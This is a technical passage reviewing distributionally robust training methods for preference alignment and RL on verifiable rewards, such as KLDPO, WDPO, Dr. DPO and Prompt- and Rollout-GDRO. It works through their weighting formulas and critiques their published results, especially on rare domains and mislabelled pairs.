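Here P is the distribution of the training pairs, D measures the distance between distributions, and the radius ρ sets how large a shift the model should withstand. When ρ = 0, the method reduces to ordinary training.

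### Measuring the distance

Ordinary training gives each of n pairs the weight 1/n. Suppose Q gives them the weights q₁ to q_n instead, which also add up to one. Three common distances compare the two sets of weights:

- The KL divergence is q₁ log(nq₁) + … + q_n log(nq_n).
- The chi-squared divergence is the average of (nq_i − 1)² over all pairs.
- The total variation distance is half the sum of |q_i − 1/n|, which is the fraction of the weight that has to move.

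All three can only reweight pairs that are already in the data. The Wasserstein distance also allows the pairs themselves to change. It is

W(Q, P) = (minimum average of d(z, z′)^p)^(1/p)

where d is a distance between two preference pairs, p is at least 1, and the minimum runs over all ways of matching the pairs z of P with the pairs z′ of Q. A Wasserstein uncertainty set therefore contains pairs that nobody collected, such as a reworded version of a chemistry question. Which pairs count as close depends on d, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this distance may not match people's idea of similarity.

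### From a KL radius to exponential weights

To find the worst distribution in a KL set, hold the model fixed and maximise q₁ℓ₁ + … + q_nℓ_n, where ℓ_i is the loss on pair i. The weights must add up to one and stay within the radius. With a multiplier τ for the radius and μ for the sum, the derivative with respect to each q_i has to be zero:

ℓ_i − τ[log(nq_i) + 1] − μ = 0

Solving for q_i gives

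q_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / [exp(ℓ₁/τ) + … + exp(ℓ_n/τ)]

Putting these weights back into the problem produces its dual, in which a single number replaces the n weights:

worst-case loss = minimum over τ > 0 of τρ + τ log[average of exp(ℓ_i/τ)]

A larger radius means a lower temperature τ, which concentrates the weight on the pairs with the highest losses. Developers usually choose τ directly and never compute the radius.

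The other two reweighting distances also favour high losses. Under a small chi-squared radius, the weights rise linearly with the loss, and the worst-case loss is the mean plus √ρ times the standard deviation. Under total variation, the worst case takes a fraction ρ of the weight away from the lowest losses and gives all of it to the highest. For five pairs, the weights are:

| Loss | Ordinary | KL, τ = 1 | KL, τ = 0.5 | Chi-squared, ρ = 0.25 | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 |
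| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 13% | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 16% | 9% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 19% | 14% | 22% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 42% | 67% | 38% | 40% |
| Weighted loss | 0.62 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The two temperatures correspond to KL radii of 0.14 and 0.55. At a radius of log 5 = 1.61, all the weight is on the last pair.

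Batch size matters when code normalises the weights within each batch. In a batch of one pair, that pair always has a weight of 1, so the method becomes ordinary training. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, avoid this by removing the logarithm from the objective, so a pair's weight no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

### A rare domain competes with mislabelled pairs

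These formulas do not include a pair's domain. If chemistry supplies 5% of the pairs and its losses are distributed like those of code, it keeps 5% of the weight at every temperature. Its share rises only when its pairs have higher losses.

Mislabelled pairs have high losses too. Let Δ be the model's margin for the better answer, which in DPO is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. Swapping the label changes the loss from −log σ(Δ) to −log σ(−Δ), an increase of Δ, so a wrong label raises the loss most when the model strongly favours the better answer.

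Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. Fifty are about chemistry, with correct labels, and the model has learned nothing about them yet, so their loss is 0.69. The other 950 are about code, where the model has a margin of 1.5. Nine hundred of these have correct labels and a loss of 0.20, and fifty have flipped labels and a loss of 1.70. KL weighting divides the weight as follows:

| Pairs | Ordinary | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 |
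| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, correct labels | 90% | 75% | 44% | 4% |
| Chemistry | 5% | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| Code, flipped labels | 5% | 19% | 49% | 94% |

Chemistry's share of the weight never rises much above its original 5%. Lowering the temperature to increase that share eventually reduces it, because the flipped pairs receive almost all the weight.

The flipped pairs also change what the model learns about code. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε]. KL weighting multiplies the influence of a flipped pair by exp(Δ/τ) relative to a correct one, and the margin settles at

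log[(1 − ε)/ε] / (1 + 1/τ)

With 50 flipped labels out of 950 and τ = 0.5, the margin falls from 2.89 to 0.96, and the predicted chance that the better answer wins falls from 95% to 72%. The model still ranks the two answers correctly.

### KL and Wasserstein versions of DPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply both kinds of set to DPO. Their KLDPO uses the exponential weights above with a fixed temperature. Their Wasserstein version, WDPO, approximates the worst case by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

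ρ₀ × √(average of ‖gradient of ℓ with respect to the pair‖²)

The penalty is large when a small change to a pair would change its loss a lot. Text is discrete, so an implementation has to take the gradient of the loss with respect to a continuous representation, such as the token embeddings.

The theory covers log-linear policies and requires every distribution in the set to contain enough variety to identify the parameters. Under these conditions, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of preference pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Reducing the error tenfold could therefore take 10,000 times as many pairs, rather than 100 times as many. Sahu and Wells later obtained the n^(−1/2) rate for both robust methods in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025),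 so the slower rate came from the earlier proof rather than the methods.

Sahu and Wells also propose an alternative to robust DPO. At each step the model samples two answers, and training uses least squares to fit the change in their log-probabilities to the difference between their learned rewards. The robust version uses exponential weights for a KL set, a gradient penalty for a Wasserstein set, and a search over a single number for a chi-squared set. Sahu and Wells report that it performs better than earlier robust methods under shifted preferences.

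The experiments on KLDPO and WDPO use preferences from reward models, not people. In one, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, then tested it on mixtures that increasingly rewarded angry text. DPO did best close to the training mixture but got sharply worse further from it, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable. The experiment simulates a shift in annotators' preferences and doesn't involve a rare domain.

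They also trained larger Llama models on preferences from a reward model called ArmoRM, and tested them on a public leaderboard whose tasks have checkable answers. KLDPO's gains look very large. However, Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same base models with ordinary DPO on ArmoRM's preferences and got much higher scores than the DPO baseline in the earlier paper:

| Model and test | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
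| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction following | 55% | 74% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 8% | 19% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 62% | 72–75% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 3% | 22–24% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multistep reasoning | 44% | 34–36% | 38.0% |

The training set-ups differ, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3% in mathematics after DPO, below the 7% or 8% that the 1-billion-parameter model reached, which suggests that DPO had damaged the larger model. Much of KLDPO's gain may come from avoiding that damage. The main exception is instruction following on the 3-billion-parameter model, where KLDPO is well ahead of both baselines.

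The temperatures for the two larger models were 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.005, raising a pair's loss by 0.05 multiplies its weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the code applies the published formula within batches, each update depends on one or two pairs. This reweighting is much more extreme than in the five-pair example.

### Robust reward models and robust policies

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply the worst case to both stages of RLHF, mainly with total variation sets. For the reward model, each step draws a batch of preference pairs, finds the worst weights within the radius, and updates the model with the weighted gradient. They trained Gemma 2B on 400,000 pairs from a collection called Unified-Feedback and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers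 higher. Over five runs, accuracy was:

| Radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary) | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

At the best radius, the average rose by 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. Reasoning gained 4.6 points, or roughly two standard errors. In a breakdown of a single run, most of that gain came from one of seven reasoning subsets, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Hard chat, the benchmark's worst category from the start, lost 2.5 points, more than three standard errors, even though the method trains for the worst distribution near the data.

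The collapse at larger radii is expected with total variation. In a batch of 64 pairs with a radius of 0.4, the worst-case distribution gives no weight to about 40% of the pairs and 42% of the weight to a single pair. If that pair has the highest loss because its label is wrong, the update goes in the wrong direction.

Robust DPO on the same 400,000 pairs tolerated a large radius much better. On MT-Bench, which is not in the training data, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. On HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.5% at that radius but reached 70.6% at 0.8. Accuracy on the training distribution also rose, from 60.9% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.8. A robust objective should normally lower average performance on that distribution somewhat, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger training signal rather than protection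 against shift.

In the policy stage, Mandal and colleagues give more weight to prompts whose learned reward is low after subtracting the KL penalty. But a low learned reward may reflect only the arbitrary constant for that prompt rather than a poor answer. With Gemma trained on 5,000 examples, a radius of 0.1 raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench. Larger radii gave no consistent gain.

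The proof for reward models assumes linear rewards and requires a batch size that grows roughly as 1/ε² to get within ε of the best worst-case loss. The batches must be large because the worst case within a small batch differs from the worst case over the whole dataset. The difference is largest for very rare domains, which are absent from many batches.

### Dr. DPO reduces the weight of high-loss pairs

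An earlier method also presents itself as DRO for preference pairs but does the reverse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted to protect DPO from wrong labels. The loss of their method, Dr. DPO, is

−β′ log[average of exp(−ℓ_i/β′)]

and its gradient weights each pair in proportion to exp(−ℓ_i/β′). The minus sign makes the weight fall as the loss rises. With β′ = 1, the five pairs in the earlier example get 30%, 25%, 20%, 17% and 8% of the weight, so the pair with the highest loss now counts least. In the paper's own example, a correct pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair a loss of 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, the correct pair gets practically all the weight.

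Dr. DPO's formula maximises the likelihood of the labels over the KL set, so it picks the most favourable distribution, although Wu and colleagues describe the method as optimising against the worst case. Their guarantee can only apply to such a favourable distribution, not to every distribution in the set, because the set includes the training distribution, on which the average DPO loss is never lower than the Dr. DPO loss.

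When β′ = 1, Dr. DPO maximises the average probability, exp(−ℓ), that the model gives to the recorded labels, whereas DPO maximises the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. One label that the model confidently contradicts can dominate the DPO loss because a logarithm can fall without limit, but its effect on Dr. DPO's average is bounded because a probability cannot fall below zero.

Noise and shift require opposite weights, and a weight that depends only on the loss cannot separate mislabelled pairs from pairs that the model has not learned yet. In the example with 50 chemistry pairs and 50 flipped code pairs, Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 cuts the weight of the flipped pairs from 5% to 1.2%, but it also cuts the weight of the chemistry pairs from 5% to 3.2%. If 30% of annotators sincerely disagree with the majority, Dr. DPO also downweights their judgements as if they were noise.

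Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with human preferences, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. They flipped some of the training labels at random and measured how often the model ranked test pairs correctly. With no added flips, accuracy was 63.6% for DPO and 66.2% for Dr. DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 55.2% for DPO and 58.8% for Dr. DPO. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Dr. DPO won 56.7% of these comparisons without added flips and 61.7% with 40% flipped. There is no clear reason why noisier labels would produce better answers, so the win rates are probably less reliable than the accuracies. They did not report accuracy by domain.

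### Separating wrong labels from rare domains

One way around the conflict is to let only the labels vary within the uncertainty set. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for this on the grounds that developers control which prompts and answers they collect, while human preferences remain noisy however much data they gather. Jian and Yang derive a simple version. If up to a fraction r of each label may be wrong, and flipping a label adds Δ to the loss, the worst-case loss on a pair is

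−log σ(Δ) + r × max(Δ, 0)

For r below one half, this loss is lowest at Δ = log[(1 − r)/r], which is 2.94 when r = 0.05. Training stops raising the margin at that point, so the model does not become overconfident in any label. The method does not change the weight of a rare domain.

If domain labels are available, developers can combine both kinds of weighting. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, study the loss

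(1/t) log[average of exp(tℓ_i)]

A positive t gives the weights of KLDPO with τ = 1/t, and a negative t gives those of Dr. DPO with β′ = −1/t. Li and colleagues also apply the method at two levels, with one value of t for the pairs within a domain and another for the domains. In the chemistry example, setting t to −1 within domains and 2 between them raises chemistry from 5% of the weight to about 11% and lowers the flipped code pairs to about 1%. The negative value reduces the weight of pairs that disagree with the rest of their domain, while the positive value increases the weight of domains with a high overall loss. Li and colleagues report that this worked better than existing methods on classification tasks with both rare classes and noisy labels, but they did not test it on preferences.

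### Inferring the domains

Without domain labels, a method has to construct its own domains before it can weight them. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, do this during PPO. They add a classifier to the critic, the network that PPO uses to estimate expected rewards. The classifier gives each answer a probability of belonging to one of two groups, and training alternates between two updates:

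1. Update the classifier to make the average returns of the two groups, R₁ and R₂, as different as possible. A return is the total reward for an answer, with later rewards discounted.
2. Update the language model to maximise the average return minus b times the variance between R₁ and R₂.

A further change makes the KL penalty stronger for answers that probably belong to the better-performing group and lets the policy move further from the reference model on answers from the other group.

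The classifier forms groups based on differences in return, so the groups resemble difficulty bins more than subjects or populations. It would miss a rare domain with average returns. The variance formula does not favour groups of similar size, so a few extreme answers could form their own group. The arbitrary constants in the learned rewards can also distort the grouping.

Zheng and colleagues relate their method to group DRO, but the objectives differ in an important way. For two groups of equal size, the penalised objective is

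(R₁ + R₂)/2 − b(R₁ − R₂)²/4

If R₁ exceeds R₂ by more than 1/b, lowering R₁ improves this objective even though neither group gains. Group DRO's objective depends only on the worse group, so making the better group worse never improves it.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B and reward models trained on human preferences. People compared the new model's answers with those of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The new model won 38.7% and lost 25.8% of the comparisons on harmful requests, and won 28.5% and lost 10.8% on helpful ones. The rest were ties. An ablation with GPT-4 as the judge gave these wins and losses against the same baseline:

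| Version | Harmful requests | Helpful requests | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 40.4% / 25.9% | 29.5% / 6.7% | 34.1% / 17.7% |
| Without the group variance terms | 31.1% / 30.1% | 23.4% / 19.5% | 29.3% / 24.4% |
| Without the adaptive KL penalty | 35.2% / 28.5% | 24.6% / 9.2% | 31.3% / 22.9% |

Most of the improvement depends on the variance terms. The main experiments include no comparison with group DRO and cover only the groups that the classifier found. They are good evidence of better answers overall, but they therefore don't show whether performance on any weaker real domain caught up with the rest.

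More recent work infers domains from content. Jian and Yang represent each prompt and its answers as vectors and sort them into six clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. They then give more weight to the worst cluster, which amounts to running Group Robust Preference Optimization on inferred domains. The full TPO method adds the label uncertainty above and small worst-case changes to the prompt vectors. The preferences come from reward functions for emotions, not from people. When the proportions of the clusters changed between training and testing, the accuracies were:

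| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst cluster | Llama 3.2 1B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, worst cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% | 88.2% | 83.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.7% | 77.1% | 84.7% | 79.9% |
| WDPO | 82.7% | 78.9% | 87.2% | 80.9% |
| Worst-cluster weighting | 83.0% | 76.8% | 88.6% | 83.4% |

Weighting the worst cluster hardly changes its accuracy on either model. WDPO raises worst-cluster accuracy on Qwen but lowers it on Llama. Full TPO reaches 81.7% on Qwen's worst cluster, but changing the prompt vectors alone gives 80.4%, so the inferred domains contribute little.

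Even these differences may be mostly noise. Changing the cluster proportions should not affect a model's accuracy within any cluster, yet WDPO's worst-cluster accuracy on Qwen is 84.1% with the original proportions and 78.9% with the new ones. That 5.2-point gap is larger than any between the methods in the table.

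## Grouping prompts by difficulty instead of domain

Jian and Yang use clusters that group prompts by content. Developers can also group prompts by how often the model solves them, which requires no labels or clustering, only a reward that marks each rollout as right or wrong. The evidence for this approach therefore comes from tasks with verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics, rather than from human preferences.

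### Rarity and difficulty are separate properties

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts from four domains. Two domains are frequent, with 450 prompts each, and two are rare, with 50 each. In each pair, one domain is easy for the model and the other is hard. The table shows the effective shares if all gradients have the same length, rare prompts get nine times the weight of frequent ones, and hard prompts get three times the weight of easy ones.

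| Domain | No weights | Rarity weights | Difficulty weights | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent and easy | 45% | 25% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Frequent and hard | 45% | 25% | 67.5% | 37.5% |
| Rare and easy | 5% | 25% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Rare and hard | 5% | 25% | 7.5% | 37.5% |

Rarity weights raise the shares of both rare domains and lower that of the frequent, hard one. Difficulty weights raise the shares of both hard domains, but the frequent one keeps nine times the share of the rare one, and the rare, easy domain loses half of its small share. DISCO, which multiplies a rarity weight by a difficulty weight, belongs in the last column, though Zhou and colleagues recommend a milder rarity weight than the one used here. Group DRO with domain labels gives more weight to whichever hard domain has the higher loss, regardless of size. The KL weights from the previous section act like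 difficulty weights.

### How Prompt-GDRO sorts and weights prompts

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply group DRO to difficulty levels, which they call bins. Their first method, Prompt-GDRO, changes how much each prompt counts in GRPO. It works as follows:

1. Each time a prompt comes up, record whether at least one of its rollouts was correct, and average this record over the prompt's recent appearances.
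2. Put the prompt into one of ten bins according to that average: 0–10%, 10–20%, and so on.
3. Compute the mean GRPO loss of the prompts in each bin, and update the bin's score S to 0.88 times its old value plus 0.12 times the new mean.
4. Give the bin the weight exp(0.65 × S), up to a maximum of 15.
5. Multiply the advantages of every rollout in the bin by this weight.

The last step comes after GRPO's normalisation, so the weight does not cancel.

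A prompt near the edge of a bin could switch back and forth between bins by chance, so Prompt-GDRO moves a prompt only when its average passes the edge by a margin. With a margin of 3 points, a prompt in the 20–30% bin moves up when its average passes 33%, and moves back down only when the average falls below 27%.

The bins measure how often at least one of eight rollouts is correct, rather than the success rate of a single rollout. A model that solves a prompt 5% of the time gets at least one correct answer in 34% of sets of eight, and one that solves it 20% of the time does so in 83%. Every prompt with a single-rollout success rate above 25% belongs in the top bin, and only those below 1.3% belong in the bottom one, so the bins make fine distinctions only among hard prompts. These limits are uncertain because Panaganti and colleagues define the record with eight rollouts but list four per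 prompt in their training settings. With four, the limits would be about 44% and 2.6%.

The averages also react slowly. The training set has about 14,100 prompts and each batch has 256, so a prompt appears about once every 55 steps. After one appearance, the prompt's average can only be 0% or 100%. An average over five appearances would span about 275 steps, and the model may change considerably in that time.

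### Why the loss is a mean

Scoring bins by total loss would favour those with more prompts, because adding prompts raises a bin's total loss even when its mean loss stays the same. Suppose a batch contains 200 prompts from an easy bin with a mean loss of 0.2 and ten from a hard bin with a mean loss of 0.9. The totals are 40 and 9, so the easy bin would get the larger weight. Scoring by mean loss gives the hard bin the larger weight instead.

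This removes the effect of frequency from the weights, but not from the update. With scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the weights are 1.14 and 1.80. Each weight applies to every prompt in its bin, so the hard bin contributes 10 × 1.80 out of 200 × 1.14 + 10 × 1.80, or 7.3%, compared with 4.8% without weights. Group DRO would apply the weights to the average gradient of each bin, which would raise the hard bin's share to 61%. Group Robust Preference Optimization corrects for frequency by also dividing by the size of the domain. Panaganti and colleagues describe their scaling as equivalent to group DRO in expectation, but that is true only if all the bins contain the same number of prompts.

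Their experiments include a further correction that may make up for this, listed in the settings as a normalisation of the loss by the bin's share of the batch. If this means dividing the mean loss by the share, the hard bin's score rises from 0.9 to 18.9, its weight reaches the maximum of 15, and it supplies 40% of the update, unless a separate limit on the scores takes effect first. However, a bin of ten prompts with a mean loss of only 0.2 would also reach the maximum. The correction would then favour small bins as well as hard ones, so the experiments may have tested a mixture of weighting by size and weighting by difficulty.

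### A soft version of the worst group

Exponential weights do not put all the weight on the worst bin. With B bins and losses L₁ to L_B, they correspond to minimising

R = (1/η) log[exp(ηL₁) + … + exp(ηL_B)]

which is a soft maximum of the losses. The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term and at most B times as large. Therefore

largest loss ≤ R ≤ largest loss + log(B)/η

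Suppose nine bins have a loss of 0.2 and one has a loss of 0.9. With η = 10, the soft maximum is 0.901, which is within 0.001 of the true maximum and well inside the error bound of log(10)/10 = 0.23. The worst bin gets 99% of the weight. With η = 0.65, the value in the experiments, the bound is 3.54, which is larger than any of the losses. The worst bin gets 15% of the weight, not much more than the 10% it would get under equal weighting. If the losses were of this size, Prompt-GDRO without the correction for share would be much closer to average training than to worst-case training.

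The formula also assumes that each bin counts once. If each prompt counts once instead, as in step 5, each exponential in the sum must be multiplied by the bin's share of prompts, p_b. The objective then becomes a tilted loss like those Li and colleagues studied, and it can fall below the largest loss by up to log(1/p_b)/η, where b is the bin with that loss. If that bin has 1% of the prompts and η = 10, the gap can be as large as 0.46, so a rare bin can have a high loss without affecting the objective much.

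Panaganti and colleagues prove that this kind of training approaches the lowest achievable worst-group loss, but only for convex losses and fixed groups. They acknowledge that neural network losses are not convex. The groups are not fixed either, because prompts change bins as the model improves.

In the summary of the runs, the weights peaked in the bins between 60% and 90%, which correspond to success rates of roughly 11% to 25% with eight rollouts. A true worst-group objective would instead favour the bin with the hardest prompts. A likely reason for the difference is that the GRPO loss is close to zero when all rollouts are wrong as well as when all are right, as Ramesh and colleagues point out in their work on multi-task training. The result looks more like a curriculum, in which training focuses on prompts the model sometimes solves, than like protection for the worst-off prompts.

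### Rollout-GDRO and the square-root rule

The second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many rollouts each prompt gets and leaves the weights unchanged. The number can range from 2 to 12 depending on the bin, but the mean over the batch has to stay at 4, as in the ordinary GRPO runs.

More rollouts make the gradient estimate for a prompt less noisy. Let p_b be the share of prompts in bin b, n_b the number of rollouts per prompt, and v_b the variance of the gradient from one rollout. The noise in the batch is then roughly proportional to

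p₁v₁/n₁ + … + p_B v_B/n_B

The task is to minimise this sum while keeping p₁n₁ + … + p_B n_B = 4. With a multiplier μ for the budget, setting the derivative with respect to n_b to zero gives

−p_b v_b/n_b² + μp_b = 0, so n_b = √(v_b/μ)

The number of rollouts per prompt is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. For example, suppose 80% of the prompts are in a bin with a variance of 1 and 20% are in a bin with a variance of 16. The square roots are 1 and 4, so the second bin should get four times as many rollouts per prompt. With a budget that averages 4 rollouts per prompt, the bins get 2.5 and 10 per prompt, because 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. The noise falls from 1.00 with equal rollouts to 0.64.

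The share p_b cancels in the derivation, so being rare doesn't reduce a bin's rollouts per prompt. A rare bin also uses little of the budget. If the second bin held only 1% of the prompts, it would get 15.5 rollouts per prompt, which would still leave 3.9 per prompt for the rest.

The multiplier μ is a penalty on each rollout. In the example it is 0.16, because one more rollout per prompt would reduce a bin's noise by that amount in either case. The controller doesn't know the variances in advance, so it tries different numbers of rollouts in each bin and tracks how well each number performs, adding a penalty of μ × n_b to each choice. After every batch, it changes μ by 0.05 times the mean number of rollouts minus 4. If the mean is 4.5, μ rises by 0.025, which adds 0.30 to the penalty for 12 rollouts but only 0.05 to the penalty for 2. The implementation also searches for a combination of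 choices that meets the budget exactly, so μ needs little adjustment.

Rollout-GDRO reduced noise by an estimated 23% to 37% compared with equal rollouts, based on how much the loss varied in each bin. Some other descriptions of its effect are too strong. Panaganti and colleagues report that one model gave over 80% of its budget to bins with less than 20% of the prompts. But each prompt can get at most 12 rollouts and the mean is 4, so such bins can use at most 0.2 × 12 / 4 = 60% of the budget. The 80% figure probably compares rollouts per prompt without counting the prompts in each bin. The same limits mean that no prompt can get ten times the uniform number of rollouts, since the maximum is three times.

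### Which prompts deserve more rollouts?

*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) also derives the square-root rule, but for individual prompts. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the model solves a prompt with probability s, the variance is proportional to s(1 − s) in Dr. GRPO and in RLOO, a method that compares each rollout with the mean of the others. The proof assumes that a rollout's reward is unrelated to the length of its gradient.

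The square root of s(1 − s) is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 1%. A prompt with a 50% success rate should therefore get about five times as many rollouts as one with a 1% success rate. The rule gives the fewest rollouts to prompts that the model never solves, because their gradient has no variance. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes much of this dependence on s, so the rule does not apply to it directly.

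Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, recommend nearly the opposite. They take rollouts from prompts of medium difficulty and give them to very hard and very easy prompts, which otherwise often produce no gradient. Llama 3.2 3B needed at least eight rollouts to get a first correct answer on more than 28% of the questions in MATH. In their illustration, four prompts share 16 rollouts. The two of medium difficulty show both right and wrong answers after two rollouts each, so the method can use the other twelve on the remaining two prompts. They report that this improves on GRPO with the same total number of rollouts.

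The first rule makes the gradient estimate more precise, while the second makes more prompts contribute to it. The second is more useful for rare, hard domains, since the model can't learn from a gradient of zero, however precisely it is estimated. But concentrating rollouts on a hard prompt helps only if they are taken from prompts that lose little by having fewer. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, four rollouts have a 19% chance of including a correct one, and twelve have a 46% chance. Four rollouts on each of three such prompts would therefore produce 0.56 informative prompts on average, compared with 0.46 from twelve rollouts on one.

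### Results on mathematics

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-Base on the same mathematics questions and tested them on mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of science questions. Their headline measure, pass@8, is the percentage of questions for which at least one of eight answers is correct. The table also gives the average accuracy of single answers, calculated as the mean of the paper's six benchmark scores:

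| Model and measure | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B, pass@8 | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4B, pass@8 | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8B, pass@8 | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| 1.7B, single answers | 25.8% | 29.7% | 30.0% |
| 4B, single answers | 38.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| 8B, single answers | 43.6% | 46.9% | 46.1% |

Pass@8 rises by 4.9 to 7.4 points, a relative gain of 9% to 13%. Both methods beat GRPO on all six benchmark scores at all three sizes, so the improvement is not due to one unusual test.

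These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, a choice that raises every score and raises those of unstable runs most. This alone is unlikely to explain gaps of five to seven points. A weak baseline could explain more. On MATH-500, both methods raised the smallest model's score by about 13 points, and on Minerva, another mathematics test, both raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by about 9. It would be surprising if changing the weights and changing the number of rollouts had such similar effects. Both gains are measured against the same GRPO run, so they would look similar if that run had gone badly. The table gives one result per condition with no measure of spread, and repeated GRPO runs would show whether the baseline was unusually weak.

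Panaganti and colleagues tested the two methods as alternatives and did not combine them. They also did not compare Prompt-GDRO with a simple fixed weight for hard prompts. In preliminary tests, about six bins often worked best instead of ten, which suggests that the settings could be improved. The extra bookkeeping took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per step on the 4-billion-parameter model.

A smaller experiment on MATH measured accuracy in the worst group directly. Single-answer accuracy was 33.92% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO on predefined classes, and 39.6% with the smoothed mean loss of Prompt-GDRO. This is the most relevant result for worst-domain accuracy, but it is unclear what the groups were. The smoothed version kept about 24 groups active, so they can't have been the ten difficulty bins. MATH has seven subjects and five official difficulty levels, so the groups may have been the 35 combinations.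 In that case, the 1.9-point gain over group DRO would be evidence for smoothing the loss, not for replacing domains with difficulty bins. The gain is also small. If each of the 35 groups had about 140 test questions, an accuracy of 39.6% would have a standard error of about 4 points.

### A rare domain that is not hard

Difficulty bins don't help a rare domain whose prompts are about as difficult as those in other domains, because its prompts enter the same bins and get the same weights. If its prompts are easier than average, the domain loses influence, as in the table at the start of this section.

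This can be harmful because a prompt can count as "easy" before the model has mastered its domain. The top bin includes every prompt that the model solves at least half the time, whether the record uses four rollouts or eight. A rare domain with 50% accuracy therefore shares a bin with a frequent domain at 99%, and its prompts get no more weight. Worst-domain accuracy could stay at 50% while the weight goes to prompts in other bins. Binning by the plain success rate would separate these two domains, but not a rare domain from a frequent one with the same success rate.

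Developers who have domain labels could create separate bins within each domain. Four domains with ten bins each would make 40 groups, with an average of about six prompts each in a batch of 256. A domain with a 1% share would have only two or three prompts per batch, spread over ten bins, so the mean loss in each bin would be very noisy. Two or three bins per domain would be more practical.

Panaganti and colleagues suggest that their grouping would work for creative writing as well as for mathematics because it requires no labels. The grouping still needs a definition of a correct answer. A developer could count a story as correct if its learned reward exceeded a threshold, but the bins might then reflect only the arbitrary constants in the rewards.

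### Prompts that no rollout solves

Prompt-GDRO cannot help with prompts that no rollout solves, because their gradient is zero and remains zero even when multiplied by a weight of 15. On the smallest model, about 45% of the prompts were still in the bottom bin at step 605. On the largest model, that bin was almost empty by step 430, so the limitation affects weak models most.

Extra rollouts help when the success rate is low but not zero. With a success rate of 1%, going from 4 to 12 rollouts raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 4% to 11%. *POPE* (2026) argues that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt the model cannot solve, even with larger batches or longer training, while the model keeps sharpening its answers to easy problems.

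*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard prompts on which a model makes no progress for many steps and then abruptly succeeds. Prompt-GDRO would respond late to such a jump because its running average still includes the earlier failures.

Learning from other prompts may help cause the jump. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a task on which the tested baselines never succeeded, but adding easier examples of the task worked. This is a reason to be cautious with difficulty weights, which reduce the influence of easier prompts that may be teaching the model what it needs for the harder ones.

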